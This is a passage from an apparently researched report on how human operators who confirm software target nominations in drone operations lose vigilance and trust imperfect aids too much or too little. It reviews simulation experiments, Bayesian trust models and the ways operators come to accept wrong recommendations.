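The students were bored rather than overloaded. They rated their workload at about 36 out of 100. Their reported engagement with the task fell by 1.3 standard deviations, but their distress didn't rise. After 45 minutes they let more images time out without opening them. In a real system, what happens to unanswered nominations would matter a great deal.

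### Why the students relied on the software less

The share of tank recommendations that students accepted fell over the two hours, most steeply with the 60% software. At first they accepted more recommendations than the software's accuracy justified, and by the end fewer. The researchers had expected tired students to rely on the software more, since accepting a recommendation takes the least effort.

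The researchers suggest that judging the software is an extra task, and that tired people stop doing it and just look at the tanks. An earlier, much busier version of the same simulation gives this some support, because overloaded people also used the software less. The students may instead have learned how often the software was wrong, which would explain why dependence fell faster with the 60% software. This explanation accounts less well for why dependence fell at all with software that was right 86.7% of the time, especially after an hour's training with it.

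Whatever the reason, the result is weak evidence about trust drift, because the students had little chance to experience working with software that is nearly always right. Software that is 60% right makes 24 errors in 60 images, and software that is 86.7% right makes eight. If errors come at random, the better software makes an average of six or seven correct recommendations between errors, and the chance that its next 20 are all correct is only about 6%. With 3% of nominations wrong, as in the earlier examples, the average run of correct ones is about 32.

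The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how often students caught the software's errors, because the researchers scored every decision, including those where the software was right. With the better software, a student who accepted everything would have been 86.7% accurate.

The catch rate can, however, be worked out from accuracy and dependence together. Let *r* be the share of recommendations that are right, *H* the catch rate and *F* the false rejection rate. Then:

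accuracy = r(1 − F) + (1 − r)H

dependence = r(1 − F) + (1 − r)(1 − H)

The first term is the same in both lines, because accepting a correct recommendation counts towards accuracy and towards dependence. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it, and rearranging what remains gives:

H = ½ + (accuracy − dependence) ÷ 2(1 − r)

If accuracy and dependence fall by the same number of percentage points, the catch rate hasn't changed. Suppose the software is right 60% of the time, and the baseline operator has a catch rate of 84% and a false rejection rate of 16%. Accuracy is then 84% and dependence 57%. If both fall by 12 points, to 72% and 45%, the operator still catches 84% of the errors but rejects 36% of the correct recommendations instead of 16%.

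Something like this may have happened to the students. Their accuracy and dependence didn't fall in step, so the catch rate probably moved as well, and it may have dropped during the worst blocks. But in the last 15 minutes accuracy was back at its starting level while dependence was lower than at the start. By the formula, the students were then catching *more* of the software's errors than at the beginning, and rejecting more of its correct recommendations too. Their criterion had shifted towards rejecting, whereas in the standard vigilance experiments people become more reluctant to respond. (This assumes that the software was about equally reliable in the first and last blocks, and that images which timed out don't distort either measure.)

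The experiment is therefore good evidence that decisions get worse during a long, dull mission with imperfect software, but much weaker evidence that people catch fewer of the software's mistakes.

### How soon the decline begins

Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, tested soldiers instead of students, using a drone simulator at a US Army laboratory. (UAS stands for unmanned aerial systems, or drones.) The 22 soldiers watched a map on a tablet and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy symbol appeared. Each session lasted four hours, with a 15-minute break in the middle. The soldiers saw four events a minute for two hours and 19 a minute for the other two. About half started with the slower rate.

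In the slow version, accuracy was about 92% in the first 15-minute block, 88% in the second and roughly 80% for the rest of the two hours. Each block contained about 60 events, so the soldiers went from around five errors per block to around 12. This decline matches Mackworth's timing much more closely than the Florida result does.

In the fast version, accuracy averaged about 91% and didn't fall significantly during the first session, which is surprising because a faster stream of events usually makes the decline steeper in the laboratory. The fast version's rate is close to the 17 decisions a minute that one person would face at the pace US army leaders hoped for. But in a second session on another day, the soldiers' accuracy in the fast version was highest in the first 15 minutes and significantly lower from the 30th minute to the 105th.

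The statistical evidence is not strong. An analysis of both versions together found no significant result for accuracy, and when Kelley and colleagues analysed the slow version separately, the decline only just reached the usual threshold for significance. None of the soldiers was recruited for experience as a drone operator. They also had no software recommendations to judge, which lets the experiment measure the effect of time on task separately from trust in an aid but makes the job less like target confirmation.

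On the second day Kelley and colleagues also tried two ways of keeping people alert. One group steered the drone's camera by hand as an extra task, and another wore a visor with a bright blue-green light for five minutes before each half of the session. Two groups had five soldiers each and the third had ten, which is too few to show whether either method works.

Detection also fell within half an hour in work that resembles an image analyst's. French, Carretta and Flach (2011), in *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, had 16 employees of a US air force base watch two simulated video feeds of city traffic junctions for 45 minutes. They had to spot 11 kinds of suspicious behaviour, which occurred about once every two and a half minutes and typically stayed in view for 11 seconds. The number they spotted fell in the second 15 minutes and partly recovered in the third.

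False alarms also fell and then rose again, which points to a change in the criterion. A scene full of people going about their day offers many chances for false alarms, so this experiment is less affected by the measurement problem that arises when false alarm rates are near zero.

Random interruptions didn't help the watchers. Some heard an alarm and others had to put spoken digits in order, but neither group did better than when left alone. In an earlier experiment by St. John and Risser, similar interruptions cut misses by about 30%, but they came only after someone had missed a target. French and colleagues think this timing may explain the difference, although the two tasks also differed in several other ways. A system that interrupts operators when they have stopped paying attention would need a way to detect this, such as a planted error or a physiological sensor.

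The same 16 people also did a 12-minute version of the classic laboratory test, picking out letters that flashed for 40 milliseconds. They rated its workload at 62.5 out of 100, against about 34 for the video feeds, which is close to the Florida students' rating of 36. So the simulated missions seem to be a different kind of work from the laboratory tests, less taxing and probably duller, but performance in them still falls.

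### Something to do

If having too little to do causes part of the problem, giving people more to do should help, and two related experiments suggest that it can. In 2005 Gunn and colleagues asked people to watch for threat warnings during a simulated target search, and detection declined over about 32 minutes. In a 2007 follow-up, Parsons and colleagues let people use the mouse to destroy threats they detected to their drone, and detection did not decline.

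A confirming operator's decisions also have consequences, but the visible one, a strike, follows from accepting a nomination. When an operator rejects one, usually nothing happens. If action keeps people alert by giving their detections a purpose, it may help operators watch for targets but do little to help them find the software's mistakes. Rejections could have a visible consequence too if, for example, the image went to a colleague who replied with a second opinion. Neither experiment tested this.

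People with almost no work to do often turn to other activities. Hart's *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010) reports a four-hour experiment at MIT in which volunteers sat in groups of three in a mock control room. Each supervised four unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. Software did most of the planning and prompted them for a decision every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Only one new target became available to find each hour. The room had internet access, magazines and snacks, and the volunteers kept their phones and books. Hart obtained complete data from 30 people.

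The mission required participants to act less than 2% of the time, but on average they were active 11% of the time because they asked for new plans and ordered extra searches. This helped them find and destroy targets but interfered with tracking, which the software did best without intervention. Each additional percentage point of time that a participant spent operating the system was associated with a drop of about 0.6 points in the share of time that targets were tracked. Boredom could have had a similar effect in Florida, where students increasingly overruled software that was right most of the time. If that speculative explanation is correct, bored operators might reject too many correct nominations as well as accept too many wrong ones.

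Video recordings showed that the volunteers focused on the screen 34% of the time, divided their attention 22% of the time and were completely distracted the other 44%. Focused attention fell from the first hour to the third and then levelled off. One volunteer slept for nearly half an hour.

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, appear to describe the same experiment but draw a more hopeful conclusion. The second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the time but scored only 1% below the best. Four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Reaction times to the system's prompts generally fell over the four hours, even as participants paid less attention overall.

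Hart describes how the runner-up performed well despite spending about two hours in a political argument with another volunteer. He looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour. The other volunteer looked away from the conversation whenever he did, but at her own laptop instead of the mission, and she wasn't among the top performers.

His method of glancing at the screen 42 times an hour, or about once every 86 seconds, worked because the vehicles carried on by themselves and noticing an event a minute late did little harm. In the Florida simulation, where each tank image disappeared after 20 seconds, someone glancing that often would have missed most of them. Where nominations wait for an answer, looking away between them may do no harm and could even act as a short rest. The danger is that an operator confirms a nomination while distracted, without fully considering the evidence. Cummings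 and colleagues' results don't bear on that danger, because their volunteers rarely had to judge whether the software was right about a target.

Choosing people who cope well with boredom might also help, but these experiments give little guidance on whom to choose. In the Florida simulation, none of five standard personality traits predicted performance. Scores on the short laboratory test didn't predict performance with the video feeds, though 16 people is a small sample for finding such a link. Six of the eight best performers in Hart's experiment had military experience, compared with 43% of all the volunteers. People who often played video games did worse than others at destroying hostile targets, whereas in the busier version of the Florida simulation, experience with shooting games was associated with higher accuracy on the tanks. Hart thinks that gamers may be used to constant stimulation,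 in which case some operators who do well on busy shifts might do poorly on quiet ones.

### The recovery at the end

The Florida students recovered even though they hadn't rested. With the 60% software, their accuracy on the tanks rose from two standard deviations below its starting level to slightly above it between one 15-minute block and the next. The researchers explain this as an "end effect", a last effort that people make when they know a task is nearly over. The students could see on the map that the drones were approaching the ends of their routes. Psychologists had described the effect by 1963.

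Some of the other experiments show hints of the same pattern. French and colleagues' volunteers spotted more in the last 15 minutes than in the middle 15. Kelley and colleagues found that in the final block of the fast version on the second day, accuracy was no longer significantly below its starting level. The few soldiers who did the camera-steering task also seemed to improve in the last 15 minutes of the slow version. In Hart's experiment, the timeline on the screen turned grey half an hour before the end, which signalled fairly clearly that the session was nearly over, but focused attention in the fourth hour did not differ significantly from that in the third.

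Easier images at the end could explain part of the Florida recovery. If most of it came from extra effort, though, the students could have done better during the slump. Similarly, detections in Mackworth's study rose sharply after a telephone call an hour into the watch. This is partly good news for a commander, because poor performance late in a watch isn't necessarily beyond repair. But an operator in the third hour of a long shift has no end in sight to work towards. A recovery like this also raises a test's average score if the last few minutes are included.

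### Shifts, sleep and fatigue in real crews

Real shifts are at least twice as long as the longest of these simulations. Kelley and colleagues write that drone operators' schedules often allow for eight-hour shifts, and French and colleagues give eight hours as the typical interval between crew changes on long missions. According to MIT News, operators of the Predator, a drone the US Air Force used for surveillance and attack, could work shifts of up to 12 hours. They spent most of that time watching and waiting. Cummings gives the example of parking a drone over a house until someone comes in or out.

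People whose job is monitoring often get breaks from it, so an eight-hour shift may include less than eight hours of monitoring, depending on how often someone relieves the operator. Some critics of the laboratory research think these breaks limit the decline in vigilance.

Tvaryanas, Thompson and colleagues studied shift work among US Air Force drone crews in 2006, and in 2009 Tvaryanas and Macpherson compared pilots' fatigue before and after a change in their shifts. In these and later surveys, operators commonly said that long missions were tiring and that they had trouble sustaining attention. The surveys were done before Maven, when crews mostly searched the video themselves. Software that finds the targets could make the work less monotonous, or it could leave operators with only the monotonous tasks.

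Kelley and colleagues cite a 2014 investigation of more than 400 US military drone accidents and mishaps since 2001, which listed inattention among the main causes. This suggests that trained crews at work, and not only students, have lapses of attention. Crashes are hard to overlook, but there is no comparable count of wrong confirmations.

The simulations leave out much of what makes a real shift tiring. Kelley and colleagues accepted only soldiers who had slept for at least six hours the night before. They also banned caffeine for 16 hours beforehand, which probably made regular coffee drinkers perform worse. Drone crews who work nights may well have slept less, but they can drink coffee. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people are particularly poor at watching for rare signals after disrupted sleep. In the study of North American air defence operators, detection declined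 only on the midnight shift. A simulation with rested people could therefore miss a decline that appears at night, even if it lasted as long as a real shift.

Shorter watches would reduce time on task but require more handovers. An incoming crew is fresher than the one it replaces but at first knows less about the situation. An operator who has watched a house for three hours may recognise the man the software has just nominated as the neighbour who came out earlier to feed his goats. An operator who sat down five minutes ago has to rely on the handover notes.

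## How trust grows with each correct recommendation

The operator who takes over at a handover is rested, but if they have seen the software nominate real targets for weeks, they will probably start the watch expecting it to be right. Each further correct nomination can strengthen that expectation.

### Two feedback loops

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, explain changes in trust with two feedback loops. The first begins when an aid gives correct advice, and the operator trusts it a little more and puts less effort into checking. If nothing bad happens, the saved effort encourages the operator to check even less next time. Bad outcomes are less likely when the aid is more reliable. The second loop begins when the operator notices a failure, trusts the aid less and checks more.

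In one experiment, engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid's first diagnosis was wrong, it took about 20 correct ones to restore the students' trust. When the first failure came after 20 correct diagnoses, trust dropped slightly below where it had started. Students who had met an early failure still checked nearly everything even after their trust recovered.

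The idea that trust responds to each success and failure goes back to John Lee and Neville Moray, who in 1992 studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. In their model, trust depends on its own previous level, on how well the task is going and on whether the automation has just failed. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, also tracked operators' confidence in their own manual control. An operator who is tired and less sure of their own judgement late in a watch could depend on the software more, even if their trust in it hasn't changed.

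The first loop also resembles "learned carelessness", in which people learn to skip a precaution because skipping it saves effort and usually does no harm. *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness* (Lüdtke and Möbus, 2005) used the idea in a model of pilots' behaviour, to predict errors while a cockpit is still being designed. Learned carelessness doesn't require a mistaken belief. An operator may know that 3% of nominations are wrong and get into the habit of skipping checks anyway, because 97% of them would have found nothing. Telling operators the true error rate would correct a mistaken belief, but it might not break the habit.

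### How fast beliefs could change

A simple model shows how quickly an operator's expectations could change. Suppose a new operator starts out as if they had already seen ten nominations, eight correct and two wrong. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(8, 2), after the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion. After *n* correct recommendations and no errors:

believed error rate = 2 ÷ (10 + n)

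The operator expects 20% of recommendations to be wrong at the start, 4% after 40 correct recommendations and 1% after 190. At 50 recommendations an hour, 190 take less than four hours. These numbers and the costs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured what error rate operators who confirm targets expect at first or how quickly their expectations change.

People may learn more slowly than the Bayesian calculation above implies. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each of ten answers per task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated its future accuracy. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as such a calculation would imply. One way to represent this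 is to count each outcome as half an outcome, which would double the number of correct recommendations needed to reach any given belief.

Their beliefs about the AI also carried over between tasks. When a belief was ten points higher at the end of one task, it was typically three to four points higher at the start of the next, although the AI's accuracy ranged from 30% in grammar to 90% with pictures. If operators do the same, the trust they develop when software finds tanks correctly could carry over to its nominations of people, which may be much less reliable.

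Trust may also grow in jumps. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67% of the estimates didn't change after an outcome. The rest moved about as far, on average, as the Bayesian calculation implied. Some people may have revised their beliefs slightly without moving the slider, so an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that the person learned nothing.

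### When checking stops seeming worthwhile

Checking takes time, so an operator who weighs costs against benefits will check a nomination only if:

believed error rate × chance that the check finds the error × cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose a check finds 80% of errors, and an error is 50 times as bad as the effort of a check. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (0.8 × 50), or 2.5%. The operator who started at Beta(8, 2) reaches it after 70 correct recommendations, when the estimated error rate is 2 ÷ 80, or 2.5%. At 50 nominations an hour, that takes 84 minutes.

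If the true error rate is 3%, checking is still worthwhile, but the chance of 70 correct recommendations in a row is 0.97⁷⁰, or about 12%. Roughly one in eight new operators would therefore stop checking too early because of a lucky start.

Time pressure makes this more likely. If a growing queue makes each check twice as burdensome, the threshold rises to 5%, and the operator reaches it after only 30 correct recommendations. The chance of a run that long is 40%.

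The example gives errors far too little weight for most strikes. If a check takes a minute, it treats a wrong attack as no worse than losing 50 minutes of an operator's time. If an error is instead 10,000 times as bad as a check, the threshold falls to 0.0125%, and the software would have to make 15,990 correct recommendations in a row to reach it. Software that is wrong 3% of the time has practically no chance of doing that, so an operator who gave errors this much weight and learned of every one would keep checking.

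### When a failure counts for more

The basic model gives a success and a failure equal weight, but people generally react more strongly to failures. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) traces this finding back to Lee and Moray. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, include it by giving failures a separate weight. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as *w*, then:

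believed error rate = (2 + w × failures) ÷ (10 + successes + w × failures)

They tested their model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images with help from an imperfect detector. Participants rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials. For most participants, the detector's failures affected trust more than its successes did. The model's predictions were typically off by 0.07 on a trust scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for a version of Lee and Moray's model. The model fit some people much better than others, since some participants' trust swung widely and four almost always reported very little trust. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) used the same kind of model and also sorted people into three types.

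The table shows what happens if the operator notices an error immediately after 70 correct recommendations.

| Weight of the error (w) | Believed error rate afterwards | Correct recommendations needed to return to 2.5% | Chance of that many in a row if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 39 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 59 | 17% |
| 2.5 | 5.5% | 98 | 5% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 195 | 0.3% |

Guo and Yang give failures a weight of 2.5 in one illustration. The students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment may have weighted them even more heavily. If their trust ratings worked like the Beta(8, 2) belief, needing about 20 successes to make up for one early failure would imply a weight of about 5.

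An operator who notices every error and gives it extra weight tends to check too much. With a weight of 2.5 and a true error rate of 3%, the believed error rate settles at about 7%. Under Guo and Yang's formula, trust in a reliable aid therefore doesn't have to grow until checking stops.

A single failure can affect trust more than a single success, but successes are far more common, so their total effect can still be larger. In the simulations of *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), each failure had 1.5 times the effect of a success, yet total gains in trust exceeded total losses in every scenario. Trust ended highest in the scenario with the unreliable robot, where the team performed worst.

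Experience can also teach people which recommendations to doubt. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the correct answer each time. With an overconfident AI, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% in the last ten trials, and their sensitivity (d′) rose.

A confirming operator would have much less to learn from than the people in Li and Steyvers's study. The AI in that study was wrong half the time, so people saw about 25 errors in 50 trials. At a 3% error rate, 50 nominations contain one or two errors, and the operator may not find out which they were.

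### Errors that nobody reports back

Guo and Yang's model assumes that people learn the outcome immediately after each task, which they list as a limitation. This assumption often won't hold in target confirmation. An operator who never hears that a strike hit the wrong person or object will count the software's recommendation as another correct one, so trust will grow faster than the software's actual record justifies.

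The effect can be large even for a diligent operator. Suppose the operator checks every nomination and finds 80% of the errors. If 3% of nominations are wrong, the operator sees errors in only 2.4%. If the operator gives errors and successes equal weight, their estimate of the error rate will settle at 2.4%. This is just below the 2.5% threshold above which checking is worthwhile, so the operator will wrongly conclude that it isn't. To avoid this mistake, they would have to allow for the errors they missed.

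Giving failures extra weight provides some protection, but only if the operator notices enough of them. With a weight of 2.5, the believed error rate stays above the threshold in the long run if the operator notices at least about a third of the errors. With a weight of 5, the operator needs to notice only about a sixth.

Unnoticed errors also make a misleading start more likely. The chance of 70 recommendations in a row without a noticed error is 12% if the operator notices every error, 35% if they notice half, and 81% if they notice one in ten.

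An operator who stops checking may have no way to discover that this was a mistake. If no errors come to light in another way, such as a report from the ground, then after another 1,000 confirmations the operator would estimate the error rate at about 0.2%, even though around 30 of those nominations were wrong. The operator's trust would keep rising even if the software became less accurate in a new area or after an update.

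*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026) builds a similar difference into a simulation of 400 AI users. They learn whether an answer is correct only if they verify it. If they use it unchecked, they get a weaker signal that makes the AI look better than it is. In the targeting example, trust would grow only a little more slowly if each unchecked confirmation counted as half a success. The believed error rate after the further 1,000 confirmations would be 0.3% instead of 0.2%.

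In the same simulation, people who saw others using answers unchecked became more willing to do so themselves, which raised a measure of overreliance from about 0.3 to 0.5. Making checks visible to others reversed the effect. Operators in a targeting cell may influence each other in the same way, especially if they can see how quickly their colleagues clear the queue but not how carefully they look.

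False rejections can make the software look worse than it is. An operator who rejects a correct nomination may believe they have caught an error, and often nobody will correct them. Without feedback, the baseline operator, who rejects about 179 of every 1,000 nominations, might conclude that 18% were wrong.

Missing feedback therefore raises trust too far mainly in operators who rarely reject anything. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, and wrongly accepting one is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the best criterion is about 1.7. An operator who uses it rejects only about 10 in 1,000 recommendations and may conclude that 1% are wrong. If they then choose the best criterion for a 1% error rate, they reject about 3 in 1,000, and the software seems even more accurate.

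Missing feedback can also make errors seem less serious. A check takes the operator's time and effort immediately, but they suffer for a mistake only if they hear about it. Suppose they hear about one mistake in ten and give no thought to the others. The burden of an error, as they experience it, falls from 50 times that of a check to five times, and the expected error rate above which checking seems worthwhile rises to 25%. Someone who expects 20% errors would then see no reason to check even the first nomination. Most operators presumably do care about mistakes they never hear of, but they also feel pressure from the queue they can see.

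### When less checking is reasonable

In 2000, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing an automation failure doesn't prove that an operator was complacent. Someone with several things to monitor can't watch them all at once, so even a person who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often the operator should check and then show that the operator checks less often.

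By this standard, an operator who stops checking after 70 correct recommendations may or may not be complacent. With the example's original costs, stopping is reasonable if the true error rate is 1%, because the expected benefit of a check is 0.4 times its cost. At 3%, the benefit is 1.2 times the cost, so the operator should keep checking. But the operator can't easily tell these cases apart, because the chance of 70 correct recommendations in a row is about 50% at a 1% error rate and 12% at a 3% error rate.

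An operator can check too little even after weighing the available evidence carefully. "Complacency" is a useful name for the gap between how much operators check and how much they should, but it doesn't explain well who is at fault. A commander who knows the software's measured error rate and doesn't share it is at least as responsible as the operator who guesses wrong.

The harm an error would do matters more to this judgement than the operator's exact beliefs. When the nominated targets are people, almost any plausible estimate of that harm makes checking worthwhile at a 3% error rate, provided a check has a decent chance of finding the error. But if the screen shows so little evidence that a check finds only 10% of errors, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile rises from 2.5% to 20% in the original example, and a new operator would have no reason to check. The army targeter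 who kept clicking "accept" may have been in this position. If so, showing him the evidence would have done more good than telling him to be more careful.

The threshold rule also undervalues checks because it counts only the errors they prevent. Checks also help the operator judge whether the software is still reliable, so there is a good case for checking some nominations at random even where checking all of them isn't worthwhile. Suppose an operator handles 400 nominations in a watch and checks one in ten. If the software's error rate rose to 10%, the operator would find about three errors per watch from those 40 checks.

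## Experiments on checking after a run of correct recommendations

The most direct test of whether each correct recommendation makes an operator a little less careful compared long and short runs of correct advice. People did not follow wrong advice more often after a long run, but whether they had already seen the aid fail did make a difference.

### Watching gauges that software also watches

The best-known early experiment tested whether people noticed faults that software missed, rather than whether they caught wrong recommendations. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software watched a set of gauges and corrected most of the faults. They were supposed to notice and deal with any faults it missed.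 The software's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were detecting far fewer of the missed faults than the others.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about what was apparently the first part of this work. The 24 participants faced 16 gauge faults every ten minutes. In the constant-reliability group, the software caught 14 of the 16 for half the people and 9 for the other half, leaving two or seven for the person to find. In the other group, the software alternated between these levels. After the first 40 minutes, people in the alternating group were catching over 80% of the faults the software missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. When the researchers switched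 the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

It's tempting to read this as trust growing with experience, but some of the details don't fit. Everyone had detected faults well when practising by hand, and the constant group's detection seems to have dropped soon after the software took over and then stayed low. It didn't sink gradually over the four sessions. People whose software missed seven faults in 16 also did about as badly as those whose software missed two. Software that is wrong nearly half the time can't produce long runs of success. (There were only six people at each level, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.)

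Parasuraman and colleagues preferred the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Software whose reliability changes repeatedly would prevent them from forming a fixed view.

The simulation may also have hidden the software's failures. If nobody noticed a fault that the software had missed, the fault corrected itself after ten seconds. Someone looking elsewhere might therefore never learn that the software had failed, just as an operator might never hear that a strike hit the wrong person.

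When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected the faults the software missed very well, and changes in its reliability made no difference. The problem therefore seems to arise only when people have other tasks to do at the same time. Parasuraman and colleagues had also told people to concentrate on steering and fuel because software would monitor the gauges, so people who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, low detection alone doesn't show that anyone was complacent. But the people whose software alternated in reliability caught more faults than the others while steering and managing fuel just as well, which suggests that the others could have checked the gauges more often without doing much worse at their other tasks.

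*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which failure to monitor was the main problem. Distraction by another task was the most common reason, and relying too much on automation was a separate category. An operator who only confirms nominations may be less at risk from distraction than one who also answers messages, picks weapons and watches a second screen.

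### A wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones

The life-support experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues is a closer match to target confirmation, because the aid made a recommendation and a person had to accept or reject it. The 88 engineering students first spent about four hours learning the system, including how to diagnose faults without help, and had to pass a 45-minute test on another day. In the main session, the aid proposed a diagnosis for each fault and carried out the repair if the student confirmed it. The simulation hid tank levels, flow rates and graphs until the student clicked on them, then showed each one for ten seconds, so the researchers could record exactly which evidence each student had opened. The researchers had told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnosis before confirming it.

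The session ended with a wrong diagnosis. For half the students it came after five correct ones, about 30 minutes in, and for the rest after 20 correct ones, about two hours in. Half of each group had also been given a wrong diagnosis at the start. All the students expected five half-hour blocks, so the late burst of effort seen among the Florida students shouldn't have affected the result.

The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

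| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

Altogether, about 20% of the students who had not seen the aid fail made a commission error (nine people), compared with 4.5% of those who had (two people). If the earlier failure had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the result on its own is suggestive but not conclusive.

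The length of the correct run had no significant effect. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis after the short run and five after the long one. Among students who hadn't seen a failure, errors were less common after the long run, the opposite of what trust drift would produce. But 22 people per group is very few for measuring such a difference. By a rough calculation, the longer run's true effect on those students' error rate could be anything from a fall of 37 percentage points to a rise of 10.

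Students who hadn't seen the aid fail opened 92.0% of the evidence they needed, against 97.4% for those who had, and neither figure changed significantly over the two hours. Trust ratings rose during the first 90 minutes among students who had seen only correct diagnoses, so over this short period, at least, their trust grew without a significant drop in checking.

Runs of five and 20 correct diagnoses may be too similar to reveal drift. The new operator in the earlier example, who starts by expecting 20% of recommendations to be wrong, would expect 13% after five correct ones and 7% after 20, both well above the 2.5% at which that operator would stop checking. Even if beliefs changed exactly as the model describes, the operator would still be checking at the end of both runs. At 50 nominations an hour, 20 correct recommendations take only 24 minutes.

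### When the aid makes an easy fault hard

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments with the same simulation. The second has the same number of students, the same design and identical error counts as the 2010 experiment, so it appears to be that experiment again and shouldn't count as a replication.

The first experiment divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that only diagnosed faults, the third had one that also listed the actions to take, and the fourth had one that carried out those actions once the student had confirmed. After 18 correct diagnoses over two hours, each aid gave its first wrong one. Between 36% and 50% of the students in each aided group followed it, or 18 of 42 in all. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed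 the same fault, so the fault wasn't especially difficult to diagnose without the wrong advice.

The aid was still useful overall. When it was right, students who had it diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those working by hand. At those rates, the aid would cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevented only if it was wrong on more than about 21% of faults (43% of 21% is 9%). This calculation treats every wrong diagnosis as equally bad, which wouldn't be reasonable for target confirmation. People would also probably check an aid more if it failed that often.

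Manzey and colleagues did find one gradual decline. Students opened 93.5% of the evidence they needed to test a diagnosis, with no significant change over the two hours, but they opened less and less of the evidence that was merely useful. Manzey and colleagues regard this as efficient learning, which seems fair in a simulation where a few readings are always enough to test a diagnosis. In a file on a person, nobody knows beforehand which item will expose a mistake, so an operator who learned to skip the "merely useful" items could miss some of the evidence that matters.

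Students also checked less when a check took more work. They completed 97.6% of the steps when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to test the system by changing its settings. The students whose aid did the repairs were the most likely to skip those tests. On average they settled on a diagnosis in about 21 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds in each of the other aided groups, although all three aids gave the same diagnostic help. Their aid resembles a targeting system where one approval starts the rest of the attack. These students didn't follow the wrong diagnosis significantly more often, but with 14 people in each group, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

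Other experiments suggest the form of the advice does matter. Manzey and colleagues describe work by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) on simulated command and control decisions, where accurate aids improved performance. When the aids were wrong, people made worse decisions than without help, and the harm was greatest when the aid recommended one option as the best. In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots in a simulator dealt with ice on the wing or tail. Wrong advice again did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the problem. Pilots followed the wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

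### Three routes to a commission error

An operator can accept a wrong recommendation without looking at the evidence, after looking at it but not taking it in, or despite understanding that it contradicts the recommendation. These errors have the same consequence but need different remedies.

Failure to check the evidence, which is what most people mean by complacency, explained fewer than half of the errors in the two Berlin experiments. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence they needed to reject it. In the experiment with 88 students, five of the 11 who made the error had done so, for a total of 16 out of 29.

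During the earlier correct diagnoses, the time spent per reading didn't differ between students who later caught the aid's error and those who followed it. When the readings contradicted the aid, the students who caught the error slowed down, while the others spent about as long on each reading as before.

In the experiment with 88 students, Reichenbach and colleagues tested this explanation by stopping the simulation immediately after the final decision and asking students what they had seen. Of the five who had opened everything and still followed the aid, four couldn't recall the evidence correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was actually much lower. The fifth student remembered the contradiction but couldn't clearly explain why he had accepted the diagnosis. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis,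 only four failed to recall all the evidence they had checked.

Such questions can't fully distinguish people who never took in a reading from people who forgot it immediately and reconstructed it from the aid's diagnosis. But either way, the reading didn't influence their decision.

| Route to the error | Likely pattern in a log of the operator's clicks | Students (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Some or all of the necessary evidence stays unopened | 6 |
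| Looking without taking in | The operator opens everything, for about the usual time | 4 |
| Seeing but discounting | The operator opens everything, perhaps lingers or goes back to an item, then accepts | 1 |

The pattern for discounting is partly a guess, since only one student clearly did it. An operator who studied the evidence carefully but misjudged it would leave much the same log.

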